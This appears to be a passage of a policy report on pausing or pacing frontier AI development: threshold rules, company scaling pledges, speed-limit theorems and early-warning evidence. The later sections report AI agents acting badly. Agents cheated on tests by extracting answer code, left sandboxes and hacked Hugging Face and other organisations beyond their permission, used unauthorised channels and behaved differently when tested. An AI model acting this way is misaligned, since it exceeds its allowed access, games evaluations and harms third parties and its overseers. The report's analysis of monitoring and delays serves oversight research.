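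They also list some misses. As far as they can tell, the Chinese government has not merged the country's AI projects as it does in the story. Their largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in public opinion, although they doubt that the survey they used measured this well.

Progress at three-quarters of the predicted speed is a respectable result for a forecast this specific, even allowing for its authors having graded it themselves. But the grade mostly measures speed, and moving the dates back would not fix a forecast that predicted the wrong events. The events that matter most to the argument about a halt, in which AI takes over AI research and people may lose control of it, are still in the future, and the good grades so far are only weak evidence about them.

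### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also want policies that work in many futures, and they conclude that governments should avoid restricting AI development. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that nobody can give a meaningful probability of an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of similar events, as insurers have for car accidents, and no precise model, as there is for poker hands.

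Narayanan and Kapoor don't think governments can settle the matter by compromise. Limiting who can build powerful models might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would leave the world relying on a few companies' models, and a flaw in one of them could affect everything built on it. Spreading the models widely would reduce that reliance but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. So they recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

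Most of these policies build resilience, a society's capacity to take a shock and keep working. They include early warning systems, research on risks, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders who want to use AI. The essay calls them "no regret" policies. "Low regret" would be more accurate, since they would waste some money if AI reached a plateau, but they are cheap compared with a halt.

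Narayanan and Kapoor also want to encourage competition, including the open release of models, though they admit that this might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend it cautiously and are ready to change course. But encouraging competition isn't robust by their own test, because it could do great harm if they are wrong about superintelligence, and nobody can recall an openly released model.

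Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson thinks that AI's risks, unlike those of earlier technologies, emerge without even its developers knowing, and that this justifies extraordinary restrictions on what companies release. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that models anyone can use are at most a few months behind the frontier, so restrictions delay the risks by a few months at best. They would rather put the effort into defences that work whatever tool an attacker uses. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and security experts can look for faults in hospital and power grid software.

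Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have so far done little of this, which they blame on slow and divided policymaking. This matters because a government that neither restricts AI nor pays for defences has no protection. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), which applies robust decision-making to AI companies' own rules, also finds too little preparation for failure. The rules can work well for deciding whether one company should release a model, but they are weak when something goes wrong that the company didn't anticipate.

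A more basic objection is that resilience assumes society can recover from the harm. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack, but there is no recovery from human extinction, and an AI system that copied itself and resisted removal could prevent repairs. This objection is strong when the risk is loss of control, but much weaker when it is misuse, which worries Narayanan and Kapoor more. Their idea of resilience includes making harm less likely when a shock comes, and screening DNA orders could prevent a pandemic as well as limit one.

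Suppose that, in the invented table, better defences remove the same share of the loss from sudden danger under all three policies. Once they remove more than a third of that loss, the conditional rule's largest regret falls below 40 and the rule does better than halting. Continuing without such a rule never does better than the conditional rule, however good the defences are. But if the sudden danger is extinction and the defences can't prevent it, they remove none of the loss and halting is still the best choice.

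### Whether scenarios produce a decision

A common complaint about scenarios is that they produce plans but no decision, and it is partly right. The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its 2026 scenarios and leaves out any action by the British government, so that departments can use them to test their own policies. Departments can learn where a policy would fail and still not know whether to adopt it. The AI Futures Project published its recommendations separately from *AI 2027*, in *AI 2040: Plan A* and a set of proposals for pacing American AI companies, both released in the summer of 2026.

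Robust decision-making has led to decisions elsewhere, such as the water agency's choice of a plan. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, and wanted to know whether the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much of the uninsured losses a future Congress would choose to pay.

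Two government agencies had assumed that Congress would pay nothing and concluded that the guarantee would be expensive. Almost any other assumption about Congress reversed their conclusion. Congress renewed the guarantee. Lempert and colleagues say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate, but they are describing their own institute's work, and Congress might have renewed the guarantee anyway.

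Lempert (2014), in *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, suggests looking for the combinations of beliefs that change which option is best. In the invented example, if the only possibilities are sudden and gradual danger, halting has a lower average loss than the conditional rule when the chance of sudden danger is above 25 percent. If the only possibilities are sudden danger and a plateau, the threshold is about 37 percent. Faster detection raises these thresholds to 40 and 54 percent. Continuing without a rule is the best of the three options only if a plateau is at least two-thirds likely.

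People who disagree about AI could use a calculation like this to find the source of their disagreement. Someone who wants a halt but puts the chance of sudden danger at 10 percent must think that a halt has smaller drawbacks than those in the table, or that sudden danger would be much worse. Someone who prefers the conditional rule despite putting that chance at 45 percent is relying on fast detection, and should be able to explain how it would work.

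This method is harder to apply to AI because the losses are harder to estimate. RAND could estimate the cost of a water shortage with a model of rainfall, aquifers and demand. Nobody has a comparable model of what happens when an AI developer halts work, or when a dangerous ability appears in an AI system that is already running. Until someone does, a government can use the method to learn which assumptions its choice depends on, but it will have to decide for itself how far to believe them.

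## Rules that tie the pace of development to evidence

A government that doesn't know how AI will progress can let developers continue and adjust its policy as evidence arrives. In adaptive control, someone repeatedly measures what a model can do and acts if it has crossed a threshold. A thermostat works the same way, and it works well because it responds in seconds while a room takes many minutes to warm up. An AI regulator may face the reverse, with models that improve within weeks and decisions that take months.

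### What a delay does to the loop

Suppose that an ability doubles every *d* days, and that *k* days pass between a model crossing the threshold and developers stopping. In that time the ability grows by a factor of

2^(*k*/*d*).

The delay includes the time between tests, which may be a few months, as well as the time officials need to decide. If tests are three months apart and the response takes six, nine months can pass before anyone stops. The table uses three of the doubling times that researchers have estimated for METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

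| Doubling time | Growth in one month | Growth in six months | Growth in nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1.1-fold | 1.9-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Four months | 1.2-fold | 2.8-fold | 4.8-fold |
| 89 days | 1.3-fold | 4.1-fold | 8.4-fold |

A threshold therefore has to be well below the level people fear. Suppose that models become dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of work. With a six-month delay, the rule has to stop development at 84 hours if the horizon doubles every 196 days, at 57 hours if it doubles every four months, and at 39 hours if it doubles every 89 days. Nobody knows which rate will apply, so a careful regulator has to allow for the fastest plausible one and choose 39 hours. METR trusts its current tasks only up to 16 hours, which is already below that threshold.

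Uncertainty about where danger begins lowers the threshold further. If danger might begin at 40 hours, the regulator has to stop development at just under 10 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February 2026, so this rule would have required a halt by then. Someone who favours adaptive control but is very unsure about both the speed of progress and where danger begins can therefore end up with a halt. Scher and colleagues used similar reasoning when they set their compute limit below the level of models that already existed.

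The formula also assumes steady growth. An ability that jumps can go from harmless to dangerous between two tests, however quickly officials respond.

Regulators can set a higher threshold if they agree in advance what each test result will trigger. If that cuts the delay from six months to one, the threshold rises from 39 hours to 126. Slowing development also helps. If the doubling time went from four months to eight, growth over a six-month delay would fall from 2.8-fold to 1.7-fold.

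What developers may do while a decision is pending also matters. If they can continue until someone tells them to stop, models keep improving for as long as the decision takes. Requiring approval before each new training run is safer, but slow decisions then delay development, and the rule becomes a halt if nobody ever approves. Each approval also needs to cover only a small step, because a model can gain a great deal in a single large run.

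### What companies have promised

AI companies have set most existing rules of this kind for themselves. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a scaling policy that sets out the safeguards models need as they become more capable. Such policies can appeal to people who disagree about the risk. Someone who thinks AI is harmless can accept a promise to stop after a dangerous test result, because they don't expect such a result.

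A company that promises to pause can also change that promise. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy took effect. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A rival's progress could therefore prevent a pause that Anthropic's own test results would otherwise have triggered. In June, Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026).

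Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI made a similar allowance in 2025, when it changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

Rodriguez also describes a case in which OpenAI's tests were inconclusive. The company had paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests on GPT-6 Astra. The testers found that Astra could often tell when it was being tested, and told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. A rule that requires a stop only after a bad result would have allowed this release, but a rule that requires a good result first would have prevented it.

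Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that scaling policies also cover the speed of development. Developers would evaluate how fast they were improving their models, and would need a responsible outside party's approval to improve them rapidly. This would help because fixed thresholds become too high if progress speeds up after they are set.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR based the estimate on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff, and its researchers thought that help from AI explained much of the increase. If a doubling time of four months fell to two, growth during a six-month delay would rise from 2.8-fold to eightfold.

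### Amodei's plan for pacing

In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps for slowing AI development without stopping it. The first is for companies to give outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so they can check training methods as well as finished models. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third is for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that these talks might cover a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then do the same.

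Amodei thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to advance alignment. He also wanted governments to waive some competition law, which can prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down. Altman replied that companies could start work without waiting for an exemption or a new law, according to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express.

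In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation with five requirements. Three would improve the measurements by making companies assess the risks of powerful models, submit the models to independent testing and auditing, and admit embedded evaluators. A fourth would bar companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The fifth would make them wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one.

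Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei called the wait a "control rod", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The main benefit of the wait is that people can study a model before it influences its successor. But if testing and deciding take six months, a 60-day wait ends four months too early unless someone has the power to extend it.

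Anthropic's 14-day wait, which exempts safety research, is an experimental version of this rule. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei says that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and that the company may lengthen the wait.

Anthropic said that no safety incident prompted its six-week training delay, and that it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. It also said the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is little evidence of how serious the issues were. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. This is a more substantial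 change if it lasts.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much the waiting period would slow progress, using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. These delays are longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each new generation, but they are far shorter than the year or two that Amodei hoped for.

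The delays are small because research continues with the previous model. Suppose the previous model does capability research four-fifths as fast as the new one. During a 60-day wait, it completes 48 days' worth of the new model's work, so the company loses only 12 days. The company would lose more time if each new model were much better than the last, which is also when people would most need time to examine the new model. The 126-day figure depends on a forecast that could be wrong, but the same reasoning would apply in most plausible forecasts.

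### Who could require it

Congress would have to pass Amodei's legislation. In August the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered tentative proposals for American regulation. It was a response to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The AI Futures Project defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. Under this definition, a regulator can set a date for each level instead of an overall speed.

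The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already require pacing with little preparation, though more preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. A reader replied that no existing law allows this and that passing one would take too long. If Congress took 18 months and the measured ability doubled every four months, then by the lag formula that ability would grow about 23-fold before the rule existed. Congress could reduce that risk by giving an agency the power now to set thresholds, and leaving the exact figures until later.

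The people who signed the letter may not want development to be slower than it is today. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the writer Dean Ball, one of the signatories, had in mind temporarily slowing a future acceleration to a rate "still much faster than even today's". Someone who thinks today's speed is already too dangerous would want a different law, though both might call what they want pacing.

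### Limits on prediction loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another kind of threshold in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026. Perplexity measures how unsure a model is about the next token of text. With natural logarithms, it is

perplexity = e^(loss).

A perplexity of 2 means that a model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki reports log-perplexity, which is the same as the loss and follows regular curves as developers add compute.

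On a set of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

OpenAI's chief scientist proposes that developers agree not to pass a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until researchers achieve a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. Developers could then move on to the next limit. He set neither a first limit nor a date, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports, so developers cannot yet apply the rule.

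One advantage of this design over tests of particular abilities is that it could block a large training run before it began. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models, so a developer could often tell in advance whether a run would cross the limit. Unlike a limit on compute, the rule would also account for better algorithms.

But this measure doesn't capture a large part of AI progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI had improved its models mostly through later training and by teaching them to reason at length. GPT-5, released between the two, had a time horizon about 60 times GPT-4's. A limit on loss alone would have missed most of that change.

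Pachocki acknowledges this weakness, and also that companies are hard to compare when they use different test texts and training data. Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. This figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's only because Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's test set and the two models divide text into tokens in the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggested measuring loss per byte of text, which would allow comparisons between models that divide text differently, though companies would still need a shared test set.

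Another problem is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss on a given text. If that minimum is 0.6, a drop from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the loss above it, but if the minimum is 0.3, the same drop removes only a fifth. Equal drops in loss could therefore mean very different gains in ability, and Pachocki expects small improvements to matter more as models approach the minimum.

The case for agreeing on a limit soon rests on his forecast that AI could produce a rapid series of improvements in this first stage of training as early as 2027. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not enough to keep up with those improvements. If he is right, developers who wait to see the improvements before negotiating will be trying to agree on a limit while their models are improving faster than ever.

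### What the speed-limit theorems prove

Pachocki and Amodei both want a limit that can change with new evidence. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about whether this is the best kind of rule when a company knows more than its regulator and has different interests.

In this model, people learn about a technology by building more of it and by waiting. By building more, they learn what happens at a larger scale, but they can't scale the technology back if it proves dangerous. If they wait, they learn more about the existing scale but delay the benefits of going further. Some knowledge requires both. Doctors who gave patients a low dose of a drug for ten years and a high dose for a week would still not know what ten years on the high dose would do.

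The technology is either good or bad. If it is good, society gains as the company scales it up, and if it is bad, society loses. The company learns at least as much as the regulator and can keep what it learns private. Its payoff *u* depends on society's payoff *v* through

*u* = *g*(*v*),

where *g* is increasing and convex. The company may therefore receive more than its share of the gains or bear less than its share of the losses.

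For example, suppose the next step would bring society a gain of 100 if the technology is good and a loss of 500 if it is bad, and there is a 20 percent chance that it is bad. Society's expected gain is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 = −20. If the company receives the full gain but bears only a tenth of the loss, its expected gain is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 70. The company would therefore go ahead even though society would be better off if it waited.

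Under an adaptive speed limit, the regulator caps how far the company can scale the technology at each date. She sets the cap at the level she would choose if she ran the company herself and had only her own information. The company pays no charge for scaling within the cap. The regulator revises the cap as she learns more from building and waiting.

The first theorem shows that no other rule in a broad class, which includes taxes and fixed caps, gives society a better worst-case guarantee. This holds whatever the company privately learns and whichever allowed function *g* describes its interests.

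If the company knows only what the regulator knows, the regulator can't do better than choosing the path herself, so no rule can guarantee more than the value of that path. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the speed limit always achieves at least this much. The company is at least as eager to scale up as society is, so when it chooses to stay below the limit, its restraint should benefit society too. It may have learned something bad, or it may want to keep its options open until it knows more.

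The cap provides a guarantee for the worst case, but it will hold the company back unnecessarily if the company has good private evidence that its technology is safe. Critics of regulation would consider this a serious drawback, and the theorem does not include an estimate of how often it would happen.

The second theorem applies when the technology has a finite number of possible levels. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the adaptive speed limit is then the only time-consistent rule that gives the best worst-case guarantee against both private learning and different interests. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where replacing the rest of it would be at least as good for society in every case and better in some. Other rules may match the worst-case guarantee at the start, but the regulator would later have reason to rewrite them. A company that expected this could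 change its behaviour to influence the new rule.

This matters because a promise to stop is unreliable if whoever made it will have good reason to break it. Anthropic's abandoned pledge illustrates this problem, although the company changed its policy because of competitors, which the model does not include.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider the case where a delay gives people time to make the technology safer. They assume that a bad technology can become good, for example if researchers find a remedy, and that a remedy is no easier to find at a larger scale. Both results still hold, with a cap that accounts for the chance of a remedy.

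Neither theorem determines how fast development should go. If the regulator thinks the next step is dangerous enough, or expects to learn enough by waiting, the best cap may stay where it is, which would halt development. If she can learn only by building and the danger seems small, the cap may rise quickly. Supporters and opponents of a pause could therefore accept both theorems.

The model helps explain why someone might consider the 2023 letter premature without opposing restraint in general. A halt at GPT-4's level would have relied on researchers learning while they waited, and Amodei thinks they could have learned little from the models of that time. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so researchers could learn much more from a delay now. The letter's supporters could answer that the case for a cap also depends on how dangerous the next step might be,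 which nobody knew in 2023.

The model's regulator has an easier job than a real one. She controls a single company, her cap is perfectly enforceable, and she wants what is best for society. She can also calculate the right cap because she knows the probability that the technology is bad, the size of the gains and losses, and how future evidence will arrive. Under deep uncertainty, people disagree about these things. The theorems show how a cap can protect society against a company with hidden knowledge and selfish motives, but a regulator who starts with the wrong probabilities will set the wrong cap.

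Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wants humans to keep control by using AI to monitor other AI. According to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, that would require a cap on the rate of AI progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or implement one.

### Too weak, or too useful to the leaders

Many people who want a halt think the proposed rules would do very little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, recalls comparing AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September plan to slowing to about 50. After reading the November essay, he decided that 85 would have been more accurate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more model generations separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the critical level of AI capability. A 14-day wait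 for each generation would add at most 84 days.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks this probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar responded to the essay by repeating his call for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

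Amodei replies that six weeks is a "substantial" delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length could set Anthropic back against its competitors, but it may not be enough for safety. A better reply is that his proposed law also includes a threshold rule with no maximum length, under which companies can't proceed until someone develops the required safeguard. His plan could be mild or stricter than many critics expect, depending on where legislators set the thresholds.

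That leaves much to decide later. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic prefers tests of capability to perplexity as a measure but hasn't named a specific one. Writing on thezvi, he also doubts that required audits and risk assessments would constrain a company determined to satisfy only the letter of the law. He thinks companies have given evaluators less access than promised because they want to protect their intellectual property. If he is right, the loop could lack both a number to compare with the threshold and someone able to check it.

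Other critics fear that the rules would benefit the companies they are meant to restrain. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who argues that regulating frontier laboratories, which have many lawyers, would let them write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also complains that Amodei, who says a lot about aligning AI, doesn't discuss how to align the officials who would control it.

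The Indian Express reports that the technology investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. It also reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent auditors but insisted that a handful of entities must not control frontier AI. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

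Whether a rule favours the leading companies depends on its design. A capability limit stops the strongest company first and gives others time to catch up, so it would do little to protect a monopoly. Audits and licences can favour the leaders because large companies can more easily afford them. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of its revenue, while a start-up may be unable to pay. Exempting models well below the frontier would spare most small companies, but a growing company would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. A public testing service could reduce that barrier.

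Le Pogam's objection about the regulator is harder to answer. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Both measures protect against a federal regulator that is too lenient, but they do little against one that abuses its power to block models.

The stronger rules some critics want would usually give more power to the officials Le Pogam distrusts. Publishing the threshold and the reasons for it in advance would limit those officials' discretion. Another argument for a numerical limit like the one Pachocki proposes, despite its faults, is that a company can challenge a measurement more easily than an official's opinion that its model seems dangerous.

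## Whether danger would be noticed in time

Developers who plan to stop after a bad test result, and governments that would rather pause later than now, need a warning before the harm occurs. An immediate halt requires no warning, so it appeals to people who doubt that one would come.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio call this problem an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. In a passage quoted by barnoldlaw (2026), they warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. The law firm Wiggin describes the harm of acting early as lost innovation. That is a milder harm than entrenchment, since a government can repeal a needless rule. An entrenched rule is harder to remove and may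 also take the place of a better one.

Early, clear evidence would make the dilemma much easier. Some of the most careful measurements so far have been late, unclear or both.

### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task the OpenAI model can complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR's results differed greatly depending on how it counted these attempts (METR, 2026).

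| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The measured horizon was 11.3 hours or 270 hours, depending on the scoring rule. If the horizon doubles every four months, that difference equals about 18 months of progress.

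Each rule has some merit. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, so METR usually marks the attempt as a failure. But the same model might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible, and finding a flaw in a test takes skill. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids the question, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

If a regulator had set the limit at 39 hours, as in the earlier example of a six-month delay, development would have continued under the first estimate and stopped under the other two. Even the first estimate's interval reaches 40 hours, which is above the limit.

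METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, probably correctly, that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. But relying on this trend is least useful when a model departs from it, which is when people would most need a warning.

Models may also recognise when someone is testing them. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) notes that they can change their behaviour when they do, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards. Developers monitor the reasoning that models write down as they work, but this has become a less reliable source of warning.

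### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing people who use AI instead of testing the AI alone. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* to find out whether chatbots help untrained people with laboratory work that could be misused.

Researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

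Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. People with AI did better at growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent, though this difference fell just short of significance. They also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

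After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

The trial had too few successes to establish whether AI helped. Experts and superforecasters had expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent. By a rough calculation, an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference would have required more than 600 people.

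This trial would not satisfy someone who wants proof of danger before acting or proof of safety before proceeding. It did show that a very large benefit to novices was unlikely in mid-2025, which the models' scores on biology benchmarks could not have shown. Models already outperformed experts on some of those benchmarks, yet both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

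The results came out in February 2026, almost eight months after the trial began. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows nearly fourfold in that time. Nobody knows whether models' usefulness in a laboratory improves as quickly as their software skill, but Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's ability to use them keep improving. A government that waited for a larger trial would get a clearer answer, but the models tested would be even more out of date when the results appeared.

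### The signals before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities. The attack offers a different kind of evidence, because investigators could reconstruct when the first signs appeared and how people responded.

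The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled the July response |
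| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to a test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal system | OpenAI took the system offline and made repairs, then resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None from OpenAI |
| 19 July | Another security alert | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
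| 20 July | Staff found evidence linking the agents to the attack | OpenAI told Hugging Face and began wider shutdowns |

OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face nine days after it began and 55 days after the first unauthorised internet access. Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face itself ended the attack two days after detecting it.

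Nine days is soon enough for a warning meant to change how a company trains its next model. Even at the fastest of METR's doubling times, 89 days, the time horizon grows by only about 7 percent in nine days. But the attack had been over for a week when OpenAI identified its source, so a rule designed to keep up with progress between models can be far too slow for an incident involving an existing model.

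The earlier signs are more troubling because people and tools at OpenAI detected them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response. The company acted within hours once staff understood on 20 July what had happened.

Staff might let an alert pass if most alerts are false. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its model Claude had hacked three organisations. If three of those runs were dangerous, and a monitor caught all three but also wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others, staff would have had to find the three among about 1,400 false alarms. They would face the evidence dilemma again, on a scale of hours, because stopping every flagged run would interrupt a great deal of harmless work, while investigating each one first would let the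 dangerous runs continue.

### Incidents that came to light later

Some other incidents took much longer to become known. OpenAI learned in August that its agents had gained access to an Australian government portal in June, and told the government in September. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May. KTVU reports that Google disclosed this only after The Wall Street Journal asked.

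In early September, outside researchers reported that AI agents had left about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The day after the report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

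OpenAI may have known about the wiki much earlier. Fortune (2026) reports that the posts stopped abruptly after visits linked to OpenAI web addresses, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had found the agents and shut them down. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI quickly disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which it treated as a security incident, but it treated the wiki as an example of misalignment similar to behaviour it had already made public.

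That distinction makes some sense within a company, because misaligned behaviour is common in training and most of it harms nobody. It is much less helpful to a government deciding whether to slow development. Agents communicating without permission on someone else's website may be a more useful warning than a serious break-in, because it gives people a chance to respond before anything worse happens.

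Within days, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that independent researchers had found more sites where agents apparently built by OpenAI had acted without permission. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected with its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

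### Did the warnings work?

These incidents can be read hopefully as early, mostly harmless warnings that OpenAI heeded. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which appear to concern the kind of test they were taking. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

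OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned such run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. The new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If they can't rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the models it monitors.

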